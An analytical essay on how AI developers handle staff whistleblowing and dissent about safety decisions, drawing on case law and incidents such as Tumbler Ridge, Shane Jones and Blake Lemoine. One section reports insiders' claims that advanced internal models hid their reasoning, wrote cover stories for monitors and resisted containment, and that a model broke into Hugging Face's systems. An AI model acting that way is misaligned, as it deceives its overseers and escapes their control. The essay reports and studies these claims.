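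The court returned to these criteria in 2023 in the case of Raphaël Halet, whom a Luxembourg court had fined €1,000 for his part in the "LuxLeaks" disclosures about companies' tax arrangements. It ruled in his favour but, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, confirmed that it checks whether a whistleblower wanted a personal advantage, held a grievance against the employer or had some other ulterior motive. It can accept good faith when the whistleblower believed that the information was true and that disclosing it was in the public interest. Someone who passes on a rumour without evidence cannot meet the criterion.

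A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) criticised the judgment for allowing states to set subjective and unpredictable conditions for protection, contrary to the EU framework. The two standards do differ, but this has limited practical effect on internal reports because the Convention sets a minimum that EU law can exceed, and *Guja* and *Halet* both concerned people who gave documents to journalists.

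### Four cases

These differences are easier to see with four versions of the report in the evaluation example:

- **True and malicious.** The testers did use weaker prompting than the safety report describes, and the engineer reports it mainly to get revenge for the missed promotion.
- **False but reasonable.** The log shows one attempt per question, but the testers also did a stronger run on a system that the engineer had no way to see.
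- **Sincere but unreasonable.** An employee is convinced that the test was weak because the model seems clever to them. They could have opened the log but didn't bother.
- **Knowingly false.** An employee who wants to delay the launch makes up the mismatch.

The table shows whether each reporter would be protected or, for SB 53's first standard, could use the channel. It assumes that they meet every other condition, such as reporting on a subject the law covers, and that the second and third reporters bear no malice toward anyone.

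| Test | True and malicious | False but reasonable | Sincere but unreasonable | Knowingly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2026) | Yes | Yes | No, read strictly | No |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | No | Yes | No | No |
| SB 53, use of the anonymous channel | Probably | Yes | Probably | No |
| SB 53, protection against retaliation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| UK before the 2013 reform | No | Yes | No | No |
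| UK since the 2013 reform | Yes, but perhaps with less compensation | Yes | No | No |
| US federal employees since 2012 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU directive | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| European Court of Human Rights (good faith only) | Doubtful | Yes, with some evidence | Doubtful | No |

"Probably" appears twice in the row for the anonymous channel because SB 53 does not define "good faith". A court could decide that the phrase excludes malicious reports, as the British courts did, but the Legislature applied it to the employee's belief, not their reasons for reporting. In the last row, good faith is one of several criteria the court weighs, so an employee who lacked it might still win.

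Every test already protects employees who make a reasonable mistake and denies protection to those who lie. Adding a malice condition therefore only removes protection from people who had reasonable grounds for what they reported.

### For and against a malice condition

Fairness to the accused is the best argument for the condition. Suppose that, as in the second case, a colleague reports the testers on reasonable grounds, but this time out of malice. The testers spend a month under suspicion before somebody finds the stronger run. They could fairly ask why the company should protect a person who set out to hurt them and turned out to be wrong.

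The condition may also deter abuse, such as complaints from employees who expect to be fired and want legal protection. These complaints could lead managers to take honest reports less seriously. Norman Lamb, the minister who defended the British public-interest condition in 2012, had a similar worry. The Court of Appeal in *Chesterton* quoted his view that allowing claims of a personal nature called the law's effectiveness and credibility into question.

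But a malice condition is a poor way to help the testers. They most need a quick, confidential inquiry, followed by a written finding that clears them. If the reporter has also harassed them, the company can deal with the harassment separately. The condition would also apply when the testers had run the test badly. The company could then punish an engineer for correctly reporting that it had misdescribed a biological-weapons test, and the testers have no legitimate interest in keeping that quiet.

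The British cases also show what an inquiry into malice involves. The tribunal in *Street* considered the reporter's sympathy for two people she thought her manager had treated badly, and her failure to cooperate after sending her letters. The Employment Appeal Tribunal approved of looking at events before and after the disclosure. Under cross-examination, Miss Meares had to answer a suggestion that she had written her letter to undermine her manager and assert her own authority. No document had expressly questioned her good faith before the hearing, but the appeal judges considered the process fair because she had a chance to respond.

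Those reporters had a tribunal to judge their motives, and another British decision required cogent evidence before a tribunal could find bad faith. Under a company policy, the company judges first, and the report may embarrass it. Most people who have worked somewhere for a few years have written something unkind about a colleague, and the company can easily search the reporter's messages and performance reviews for evidence of malice.

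A malice condition is riskiest for people with mixed motives. An engineer might raise a fault with the testers three times, be ignored, and then submit a formal report in anger. The anger partly results from the company's failure to listen, yet an assessor could treat it as evidence of malice. Reporters can check their grounds beforehand by rereading the log, but they can't know how someone else will later describe their feelings, so some will say nothing. The cases and policies don't show how many people this deters, but the loss could be serious if even one of them knows about a dangerous model.

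On balance, the case against the condition is stronger, and Anthropic should drop it. The company's concern about abuse is legitimate, but it can deal with the worst abuse by excluding reports that the reporter knows to be false or misleading, as OpenAI does, without inquiring into anyone's character.

There is also a good case for going further than OpenAI and protecting employees whose belief is sincere but unreasonable. British discrimination law did this at the time of *Street*. The Employment Appeal Tribunal noted that an employee who complained of discrimination lost protection only if the allegation was both false and not made in good faith, so the rule protected honest mistakes as well as true allegations made out of spite. Such protection gives employees less reason to check before they accuse a colleague, but this matters more in a statute, under which the reporter can take the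 employer to court, than in a company's promise about its own hotline. An assessor can usually close a careless report about a log within a day, and the company can tell the reporter to check the log next time.

Where a malice condition applies, a resentful employee can reduce the risk of losing protection by keeping the report to facts that others can verify. Miss Meares's complaint about bullying was a few lines in what the tribunal called a tirade, which made it easy to find that she wrote out of antagonism. The engineer's report contains no accusations against anyone, so an assessor would find little evidence of malice in it.

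## Reports that dispute a decision rather than allege a breach

Suppose the safety report in the evaluation example had accurately stated that the testers used short instructions and one attempt at each question. The launch committee read this and released the model anyway. The engineer still thinks the test was too weak to justify a release. Nobody has broken a rule, and comparing the log with the safety report would show only that they match.

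An assessor could ask whether the committee reached its decision properly or whether the decision was right. OpenAI's procedure for AI safety concerns focuses on the first question.

### OpenAI's track for AI safety concerns

OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as a concern that its models, products or services could harm customers, other people or society. This can be about weak safeguards against a known misuse or a new risk from a model's growing abilities, and neither has to involve a violation. Employees can report such a concern to the compliance team or the anonymous Integrity Line at any time.

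OpenAI's compliance team discusses the concern with experts on the subject to try to establish whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, and whether they have enough information. If so, the team may conclude that this is a business or policy decision with "appropriate stakeholder involvement", which in practice ends the matter. Otherwise it can escalate the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (which advises OpenAI's leaders on severe risks), or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI sets no criteria for choosing among them.

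OpenAI expressly does not consider its review of a safety concern a formal investigation. It sets deadlines for misconduct reports but none for safety concerns. The compliance team tells the reporter when the review is over but shares the outcome only "to the extent appropriate", so the reporter may never learn the reasons. OpenAI also warns that some employees will remain dissatisfied, because people can disagree about safety in good faith.

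In its policy, OpenAI asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether it rested on sound reasoning, but read literally, the policy doesn't require the compliance team to consider this. An employee could correctly conclude that the reasoning was poor and report it, and the team could still end its review because the appropriate people had read the relevant documents.

OpenAI has a published route for employees to dispute a decision without alleging a breach. Anthropic's published procedure covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it has no obvious place for an objection to a decision that the policy permits.

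### The case for reviewing only the procedure

Compliance staff can find out who attended the launch meeting and what they had read, but they can't determine whether one attempt per question is enough to reveal a dangerous ability. Two competent biologists might disagree on that. If compliance staff overruled the committee, they would probably be adopting the opinion of whichever expert they happened to consult.

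A company also needs to be able to settle a decision. Suppose 200 people work on a launch and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of formally objecting to it. The chance that at least one objects is 98 per cent. If every objection reopened the decision, the company would hardly ever release anything or, more likely, managers would find ways to discourage objections.

A launch committee may also become less careful if it expects someone else to catch its mistakes, and after an accident the committee and the compliance team could each blame the other.

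The procedural test does catch some serious faults. In the original evaluation example, the people who approved the release lacked sufficient information because they had read a false description of the evaluation. The compliance team could establish this without accusing anyone or knowing any biology.

### Informed decisions that are still reckless

Suppose the committee hears that there is a 5 per cent chance that the model can help someone make a biological weapon. The members understand the figure but release the model anyway, because a competitor plans to launch next week. The right people have decided with sufficient information, so the decision passes OpenAI's test. But knowing the risk makes the committee more reckless, just as a driver who sets off knowing that the brakes are failing is more reckless than one who doesn't know.

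Adding more people to the decision may not help if they all want the same thing. Suppose each of six committee members has a 20 per cent chance of approving a launch they should refuse, and a launch needs all six votes. If their errors are independent, they will wrongly approve about 1 such launch in 15,600. If the errors all come from a shared cause, such as owning stock that will rise after the launch, the figure could be close to 1 in 5. A reviewer who only counts the committee members would miss this difference.

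American corporate law has a similar procedural test, the business judgment rule, with a safeguard against this. Courts usually refuse to second-guess directors who informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal interest in the decision. OpenAI could read the last condition into its phrase "the right decision makers", but it doesn't state that condition. It also doesn't define who counts as a stakeholder, which could include the people a biological weapon would kill, who are unlikely to be at the meeting about the launch.

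Escalation is only a partial remedy. If the Safety Advisory Group recommended the release, it would be reviewing its own advice. The board's committee is less involved in the launch, though it depends on executives for much of its information.

### Asking what the decision-makers weighed

An intermediate approach would be to check whether the report contains a fact or argument that the decision-makers did not consider and that could reasonably have changed their decision. The table applies all three approaches to different objections the engineer might make, using invented details.

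| The engineer's objection | Procedural test | Middle test | Full review of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per question is too few, a point the committee discussed and answered in its minutes | End the review | End the review | Depends on how good the answer was |
| An earlier model's score rose from 30 to 55 per cent with more attempts, and nobody told the committee | Escalate if this made its information insufficient | Return to the committee | Probably order a stronger test |
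| The committee compared the model with a textbook, but an attacker could use both together | End the review | Return to the committee | Probably order a new comparison |
| The committee knowingly accepted a 5 per cent chance of a dangerous ability in order to beat a competitor | End the review | End the review | Reverse the decision |

The middle test handles the third objection better than OpenAI's test does. The committee had all the facts but had missed an argument, so more information would not have helped.

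A compliance officer can apply much of the middle test by comparing the report with the committee's record. The company therefore has to write that record at the time of the decision, including the evidence the members considered, the objections they rejected and their reasons. Otherwise the members can claim afterwards that they considered everything. Receiving evidence should not count as having "weighed" it. If an important figure was on page 180 of an appendix and nobody discussed it, the committee should look at it again.

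An employee can always find some detail that a committee overlooked, so the test requires that the detail could have changed the decision. The compliance officer would need independent technical advice to judge this, but it is a much smaller question than whether to release the model. If the officer mistakenly returns a weak argument to the committee, its members might lose only 20 minutes.

The test fails on the fourth objection, which contains nothing new, so a company needs a separate rule for such cases. If the record confirms that the decision-makers knowingly accepted a risk of severe harm, the objection should go to the board's safety committee even if everyone has heard it before. The directors may approve the launch, but they will have to accept the risk in their own names. If they share the executives' financial interest, someone outside the company should advise them before they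 decide.

### The debate before the Tumbler Ridge attack

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then killed herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June and that the company had banned it without referring her to the police.

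OpenAI has confirmed this much. It also told The Wall Street Journal (*OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago*, 2026) that it had considered a referral but decided that her activity did not meet its criteria, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) likewise quoted the company's position that it had seen no credible or imminent planning.

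Unnamed people told The Wall Street Journal that about a dozen employees debated what to do, and that some of them saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged leaders to alert the police. The newspaper reported that OpenAI's leaders decided against it. Fortune (2026), summarising the same reporting, wrote that the group of employees made the decision. Altman later apologised to the town in a letter, but the apology doesn't settle who decided.

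WXXI News' *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) described 30 complaints in later lawsuits by people who were present at the school. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that public relations had played any part and called it "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, who leads the global affairs team, was involved in the original decision.

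British Columbia's own lawsuit alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. The province bases this claim on the people who spoke to the Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises the Guardian. The claim may therefore not be independent evidence. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026) reported the province's complaint that OpenAI would not hand over the conversations. OpenAI has since lost a bid to keep them secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

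The debate took place before OpenAI created its track for AI safety concerns, but it is a good test of the track's approach. The decision passes the procedural test if the people OpenAI had authorised applied its criteria, but not if public relations staff overruled the investigators. OpenAI and the families suing it disagree about which happened, and a one-page record made in June 2025, naming who decided and why, would do much to settle the question.

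The middle test might not have helped the employees either. If the Journal's sources are right, leaders had already heard the argument that the user could be dangerous, so a formal report repeating it would have contained nothing new.

A report about the criteria might have achieved more. The attack came about eight months after OpenAI detected the account, so the danger in June may not have been imminent, even if the employees were right to worry about the user. OpenAI could have applied its rule correctly and still missed her. An employee could have argued that requiring an "imminent" threat excludes people who plan for months, or that a ban does little if users can open new accounts. The attacker did open a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

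It is harder to say whether a looser rule would be better. As an invented example, suppose 1 in 1,000 users with similar conversations goes on to kill eight people, and a referral would prevent 1 in 5 of those attacks. If each life is valued at $10 million, a referral would avert an average loss of $16,000. It would be worth making if it cost less than that on average, including the distress and loss of privacy for the 999 users who would never have hurt anyone. OpenAI told the Journal that it does weigh such costs. Outsiders know what this user went on to do, but not what happened with the others OpenAI's reviewers decided not to report, so the attack alone can't show that the rule was unreasonable.

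### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson objected to how OpenAI makes decisions in general. He worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In October 2026 he resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

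Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his view that OpenAI takes too little care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He asked AI companies to use more safety expertise from other fields. He also wanted new science, before anyone builds much more capable systems, to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary and is expanding its work with outside evaluators.

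Robinson signed his essay, and his former job gave him a close view of the launches, so his opinion deserves more attention than an anonymous remark about culture, but it is still an opinion. Iterative deployment also has a reasonable defence, since a company can learn from a weak model's failures before it builds a stronger one, but only if those failures are recoverable. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes Robinson's warning that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do far more harm than any single nuclear meltdown.

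OpenAI's procedural test is badly suited to an objection like this. All 12 launches could have passed it, with the right people reading accurate reports each time, even if the strategy connecting them was too risky. A compliance team that reviews one decision at a time would find nothing to correct. Since iterative deployment is company strategy, a report that challenges it should go to the board.

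According to Tom's Hardware, Robinson, who was responsible for OpenAI's safety reports, felt that he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change, but found this next to impossible at the speed the company was moving. Whether or not he used the formal channel, he did not believe he could change OpenAI's approach from within.

### Formal dissent in nuclear power and spaceflight

Robinson wants AI companies to learn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Two American agencies with long experience of dangerous technology have separate procedures for professional disagreement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a differing professional opinions process that lets its staff dispute the agency's positions, separate from its programme for allegations about the plants it regulates. NASA has a formal dissent process.

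OpenAI does not treat its review as a formal investigation because the goal is to improve safety decisions by giving staff more ways to raise concerns. Given that goal, it makes sense not to treat the launch committee as suspects. But a review can be formal without accusing anyone if it focuses on the decision and produces a written answer.

An AI developer could set up such a process with a few rules. The objector writes down the decision they dispute, their reasons and what they want the company to do instead. Someone who took no part in the decision reviews the objection with technical help, and the decision-maker answers each point in writing by a fixed date. If the objection arrives before a launch, the answer should be due before the launch too. The company then files the objection and the answer with the record of the decision, where directors and later reviewers can find them.

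A developer that releases models every few weeks would have to complete this in days. That seems feasible for a two-page objection, though not if the objector wants a new experiment. In that case the decision-maker should at least have to explain why the launch can't wait for the result.

The company should also check whether the process works. It could count how many objections changed a decision and review, a year later, whether events supported the objectors or the decision-makers. If none of 50 objections changed a decision, the board should read a sample of the committees' answers before concluding that the committees judged them well.

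### Staff who doubt that new models can be released

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told her that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

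Axios did not name these people, so outsiders can't check what they saw, but the companies' replies and their leaders' public statements are on the record. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. In September, the head of Anthropic's alignment research had written publicly that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe.

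Leaders who say such things in public have evidently heard the general worry, so a report that only repeats it would fail the middle test. A report would pass easily if it identified a run in which a model wrote a cover story and showed that the launch committee never saw it.

The employee should also specify which decision they dispute. The people Mills describes disagree about whether to release models to the public, and some of them about whether to train new models at all. A company could answer an objection to public release by keeping the model for internal use, but Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that this "doesn't make it safe". The model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was unreleased at the time. An employee who thinks a model can't be contained should therefore dispute its internal use as well as its launch. Otherwise, the company may agree not to release the model but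 keep using it internally, which would leave the danger in place.

### Whether a shared concern is evidence

Two dozen worried insiders can all be wrong. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they are a large share of the people who could have formed an opinion, and if they formed their opinions separately.

Suppose 30 people have tested a model, and each has a 60 per cent chance of objecting to its release if it is unsafe and a 40 per cent chance if it is safe. Twenty of them object. If they reached their views independently, this result is about 58 times as likely with an unsafe model as with a safe one. An assessor who began with a 10 per cent probability that the model was unsafe should raise it to 86.5 per cent.

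But colleagues read the same test results and talk to each other. If their opinions are so closely linked that the group counts as only three independent people, two of whom object, that result is just 1.5 times as likely with an unsafe model as with a safe one. The probability that the model is unsafe then rises from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent.

The number of people who don't object also matters. On these figures, twenty objectors among 200 testers would be strong evidence that the model was safe, provided the other 180 felt free to speak. Mills's figure can't be turned into a share of qualified staff, because Axios's sources included people outside the companies, and being familiar with a debate doesn't mean holding a particular view in it. The figure is decent evidence that a serious disagreement exists, but much weaker evidence about which side is right.

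It would also help to know who the objectors are. People who join a safety team may have been worried about AI before they saw the model, so their concern is less surprising than the same concern from a product manager whose bonus depends on the launch.

A company can get better evidence than a journalist can by asking everyone who tested the model. Before the launch meeting, each person should privately write down how likely they think a serious failure is, and why. The compliance team can then give the committee the full range of answers without names. The reasons are more useful than the average estimate because they show what the committee should investigate, whether that is one test that 20 people all cite or eight different problems.

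When many employees object, that also puts pressure on the company, whatever it shows about the risk. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, urges employees to object loudly to bad decisions, including ones that break no rule. He argues this works partly because companies fear losing staff who conclude their employer is wrong. His example is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately, which he thought would make it too hard for governments to stop dangerous AI development. After public criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws, though Wiblin doubted the change would go far enough.

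He also noted that insiders could hardly object while the company kept its proposal quiet. Any dissent process has the same limit, since employees can only dispute decisions they know about. A developer that wants to hear objections before a launch should tell the people who tested the model what it is about to decide and give them a few days to respond.

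## Grounds for ending the review of a report

OpenAI says it may stop reviewing a report early if the report is too vague to investigate or if the right people have already made the decision that the employee disputes. Anthropic gives no grounds for stopping early, since it promises to investigate every report of a possible breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Both companies presumably also close reports for reasons that their published procedures don't mention, such as when somebody has already fixed the fault.

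Rules for other institutions are more explicit. Under Article 11 of the European Union's Whistleblowing Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), member states may let public authorities close reports that are clearly minor or that repeat an earlier one. The article doesn't apply to companies, but a company could adopt the same conditions. American research misconduct rules cover how an institution may end an inquiry and what it must record when it does.

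A report often contains several claims, and the assessor should close each one separately. Otherwise the assessor can close a true claim along with a weak one. Eight grounds can justify closing a claim.

| Ground | What the company must show |
|---|---|
| Outside the channel's subject | A named person who can deal with the problem has accepted it |
| Too vague | The assessor asked specific questions, waited, and still has nothing to check |
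| A repeat | An earlier review answered the same claim, and nothing relevant has changed |
| Clearly minor | The harm would be slight even if the claim is true, and there is no pattern |
| Already corrected | Someone other than the person who made the correction has tested it |
| Not substantiated | The assessor looked where the evidence should be, and it doesn't support the claim |
| Knowingly false | The reporter knew the claim was false, and the assessor has checked everything that doesn't depend on their word |
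| Already decided | The decision-makers weighed the same information on the same question |

### Reports that belong to someone else

A channel for AI risk will also attract complaints about pay and harassment, and the assessor can close these once someone else has taken them on. In the following systems, the recipient forwards such reports so that the reporter doesn't have to start again. The Office of Research Integrity tells institutions to refer an allegation outside its rules, such as bullying or the mistreatment of research subjects, to the official or outside body responsible. A European authority that can't deal with a report must send it securely to one that can and tell the reporter without delay. OpenAI promises that anyone who receives a misconduct report they can't resolve will pass it to someone who can.

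Referral to another team is an easy ground to misuse because every team in a large company can truthfully say that a problem isn't theirs. In the evaluation example, compliance staff could call prompting a technical matter and forward the report to the testing team, which would then be judging its own work. A referral should end the first review only when the new owner has no stake in the answer, has accepted the report and has given a date for a reply.

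Microsoft's handling of Shane Jones's reports shows what can happen when a report has no owner. Jones, a software engineering lead at the company, said that in early December 2023 he found a way around some of the safeguards on DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used in its product Copilot Designer. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), a letter to a committee of Microsoft's board, Jones wrote that the company had told him to report the problem to OpenAI himself. According to AIWI's case study *Shane Jones*, he had used Microsoft's system for security incidents, and the team replied that the subject was outside its remit, that he could submit feedback on OpenAI's website, and that it would close the case.

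The security team may have been right that this wasn't the kind of incident it handles. But *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that Jones told the Associated Press that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the issues in Copilot Designer, although both products used DALL-E 3. If so, Microsoft could have fixed much of the problem without OpenAI, and someone at Microsoft should have taken responsibility for it. When a case of suspected research misconduct involves several institutions, the Office of Research Integrity suggests that they coordinate with each other at the screening stage, but Microsoft left the coordination to its employee.

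Jones also reported several issues to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. By his account, its email address forwarded messages to five employees, and he received no tracking number. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him reports to the office about the product didn't reach the product team. On 14 December Jones published a letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3. He deleted it after his manager told him Microsoft's legal department demanded its removal, and he says the department never explained why. GeekWire reported his complaint at the end of January 2024, and in March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board.

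Microsoft and OpenAI, by contrast, both said they had investigated immediately and found no issue with the existing safeguards. Microsoft said it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels" to Jones, and AIWI notes that the company also claimed to have arranged meetings for him with staff who work on responsible AI. One team may have investigated while another told Jones it was closing his case. A single tracking number would have let him, and later Microsoft's board, see whether that happened.

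### Vague, repeated and minor reports

The anonymous hotline message in the earlier example warned that the new model would "get a lot of people killed". The assessor wrote back the same day to ask which model the reporter meant and what they had seen. If the reporter hasn't answered after two weeks, doesn't reply to a second message, and the assessor finds nothing in a quick look at recent safety tests that the warning could refer to, the assessor can close the report as too vague. Most anonymous reporters never log back in, so silence isn't a sign of a hoax. The assessor should record that nobody could check the warning, not that it was false.

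A company misuses this ground if it demands details that only the company has. A contractor might know that "the biology test in March was rushed" without knowing the run number or where the testers stored the log, both of which the company can find. The company shouldn't ask for more detail than it needs to identify the evidence.

European authorities may close a repetitive report only if it contains no "meaningful new information" compared with a report whose review has already concluded. Even then, new facts or a change in the law can justify a different response. A company needs to require both a lack of new information and a concluded earlier review, because an assessor still reviewing the first report has no answer to give the second reporter. The assessor should also reread the earlier closure. If the first review looked at the wrong log, every later report about the same run could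 be wrongly closed because of that mistake. A second employee who noticed the fault independently adds evidence even if they describe it in almost the same words.

To decide whether a report is minor, the assessor has to ask how much the fault would matter if the claim were true. The employee who reported a wrong test date in the safety report was right, and the company can close the employee's report once it corrects the date. The engineer's report also concerns an inaccurate sentence in the safety report, and the testers might call it minor too, but it matters more because people relied on that sentence when they approved the release of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The assessor should also count minor errors, because nine in the same safety report would suggest that nobody checked it.

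Under Article 11, an authority can close a report because the breach is clearly minor only after properly assessing it. The authority must tell the reporter its decision and the reasons, and the reporter keeps their legal protection. If too many reports arrive at once, member states may let authorities deal with serious ones first, but the deadline for feedback stays the same. A company with a backlog can likewise postpone a minor report without marking it as resolved.

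### Faults already corrected and decisions already made

Microsoft had changed Copilot Designer by 8 March 2024, two days after Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reported that the product now blocked prompts such as "pro choice" and "four twenty" and refused to draw teenagers with assault rifles. It still produced violent car-crash scenes. According to GZERO Media, Microsoft attributed the changes to continuous monitoring and adjustment.

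If a company blocks only the prompts that a reporter listed, the underlying fault may remain. The person who checks a correction should therefore use examples that the reporter didn't supply. They should also try their check on the uncorrected version first, to confirm that it detects the original fault. In the evaluation example, the company could rewrite the safety report to say that the test used short instructions and a single attempt. The safety report would then match the log, but the test would be no stronger.

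Jones's reports also show how a company can misuse an earlier decision. OpenAI had disclosed in October 2023 that harmless prompts to an early version of DALL-E 3 could produce suggestive images, especially of women. An assessor might have concluded that Microsoft had knowingly accepted this flaw when it released Copilot Designer. But Jones also asked Microsoft to add warnings to the product and change its Android age rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+", and a decision to release a product with a known flaw doesn't settle whether the company should warn parents about it.

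An assessor needs the written record of a decision to close a claim as already decided, because "leadership is aware" doesn't show which question the decision-makers answered or what they knew. If they knowingly accepted a risk of severe harm, that risk should still go to the board's safety committee.

### Unsubstantiated and knowingly false reports

Calling a claim unsubstantiated means that the evidence the assessor examined doesn't support it. This is weaker than finding the claim false, and it means little if the assessor examined the wrong evidence. In the evaluation example, an assessor who opened the log of a different run, one that used strong prompting, could honestly report that the engineer was mistaken. The assessor should record what evidence would exist if the claim were true and whether they obtained it.

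Research institutions can close a weak allegation after an inquiry, but they need a full investigation to find anyone guilty of misconduct. Regulators had proposed to bar findings of honest error at the inquiry stage too, but according to Report on Research Compliance (2024), the final rule omitted the ban. It is fair to require more to condemn a researcher than to clear one. In an AI company, though, a finding of honest error settles only the accusation. If the testers chose short instructions by mistake, they may deserve no punishment, but the company still has a weak test.

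In 2022, Google rejected a claim by Blake Lemoine, one of its software engineers, that its unreleased chatbot system LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had experiences of its own. Fortune (2022), citing The Washington Post, reported that Lemoine presented his evidence to the company and that a vice president, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, and the head of responsible innovation, Jen Gennai, dismissed it. Lemoine then went public. A spokesperson said that Google's ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and told him that the evidence didn't support them.

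Google closed Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient because of its content and gave him an answer, and outside experts agreed with the result. Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient* quoted Margaret Mitchell, who wrote that systems like LaMDA model how people express intentions and don't develop intentions of their own. Google had also fired her, so she had no obvious reason to take its side. Gary Marcus, another critic, called Lemoine's assertions "nonsense on stilts".

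Google's explanation was still weaker than it could have been. It called the claim "wholly unfounded", although there is no accepted test for sentience. Calling it "not substantiated" would have been enough to end the review. Google also said LaMDA had gone through 11 reviews, but general reviews of a system don't show how carefully anybody examined one employee's evidence. A short published analysis of that evidence would have been more persuasive than the number of reviews.

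*Google's AI chatbot* (Prater, 2022) reports that, after his firing, Lemoine also claimed the chatbot was racist and biased. This was much easier to test than his claim about sentience, since staff could ask LaMDA the same questions about different groups of people and compare the answers. If both claims had been in one internal report, the finding on sentience would not have resolved the claim about bias.

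Journalists used "dismissed" both for Google's rejection of Lemoine's claims (CNN, 2022) and for its firing of him (Cyprus Mail, 2022). Google gave separate reasons for the two decisions, saying it fired him for persistently violating its employment and data security policies. The weakness of his claim couldn't have justified firing him, and any violations he committed have no bearing on whether LaMDA was sentient.

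To close a report as knowingly false, the assessor has to prove that the reporter knew it was false, not just that it was wrong. Companies have an incentive to treat an honest mistake as a lie, because a reporter who lies loses protection under nearly every law and policy. A second person should therefore confirm the finding before anyone acts on it.

A report that contains a proven lie may also contain real evidence. Suppose an employee who wants to delay the launch forges an email in which the head of testing orders weak prompting, and submits it with the genuine log of the biological-weapons test. Once the assessor discovers the forgery, they can close the claim about the order, but the log still shows one attempt per question where the safety report describes several. A competent liar has good reason to include real documents, because they make a forgery more convincing. The assessor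 should set aside everything that depends on the liar's word and check the rest as if it had been submitted anonymously.

### Reasons that are not enough

Some facts about a reporter or a report can affect how the assessor works but can't justify closure.

| Reason | Why it isn't enough | What it may affect |
|---|---|---|
| The reporter has a grudge | The records are the same either way | How far to trust claims that nobody can check |
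| The reporter is junior | Junior staff often run the tests and read the logs | Whether an expert should interpret what they saw |
| The reporter is anonymous | The assessor can open a log without knowing who mentioned it | How to ask questions |
| The reporter has left | The company still has the model and the records | How much the reporter can still look up |
| The reporter used the wrong channel | The company can forward the report | Who reviews it |
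| The reporter spoke to outsiders | Publicity doesn't make a claim false | Whether to open a separate inquiry into confidentiality |
| The report alleges nothing illegal | A legal product can be dangerous | Which procedure applies |

OpenAI's policy covers its employees, contractors and others who provide services to it, but mentions former employees only in the appendix for the European Union, where the directive protects them. A company has good reason to welcome former employees' reports everywhere, because some people will describe a problem only when their manager no longer controls their career. It should also welcome reports about old events. Research-misconduct rules have a time limit, but make an exception for later use of the disputed work. Likewise, a fault in a two-year-old test still matters if an AI developer uses that test on its next model.

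Employees who speak to outsiders may break a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI, for example, distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, and its agreements prohibit revealing trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure. The company can investigate such a breach separately from its review of the report. Publicity usually makes the assessor's review more urgent. When Jones announced on LinkedIn that DALL-E 3's safeguards had a flaw, he also alerted anyone who wanted to misuse the model.

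### How to close a report

The assessor should write a closure note that lists each claim, the ground for closing it, the evidence they examined and any evidence they couldn't get. Another person should be able to review the reasons later, as in research-misconduct cases. The regulation for those cases, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires a research institution that holds an inquiry to write a report that includes an inventory of the secured evidence, any comments from the complainant or the accused, and the basis for deciding that any allegation doesn't merit an investigation.

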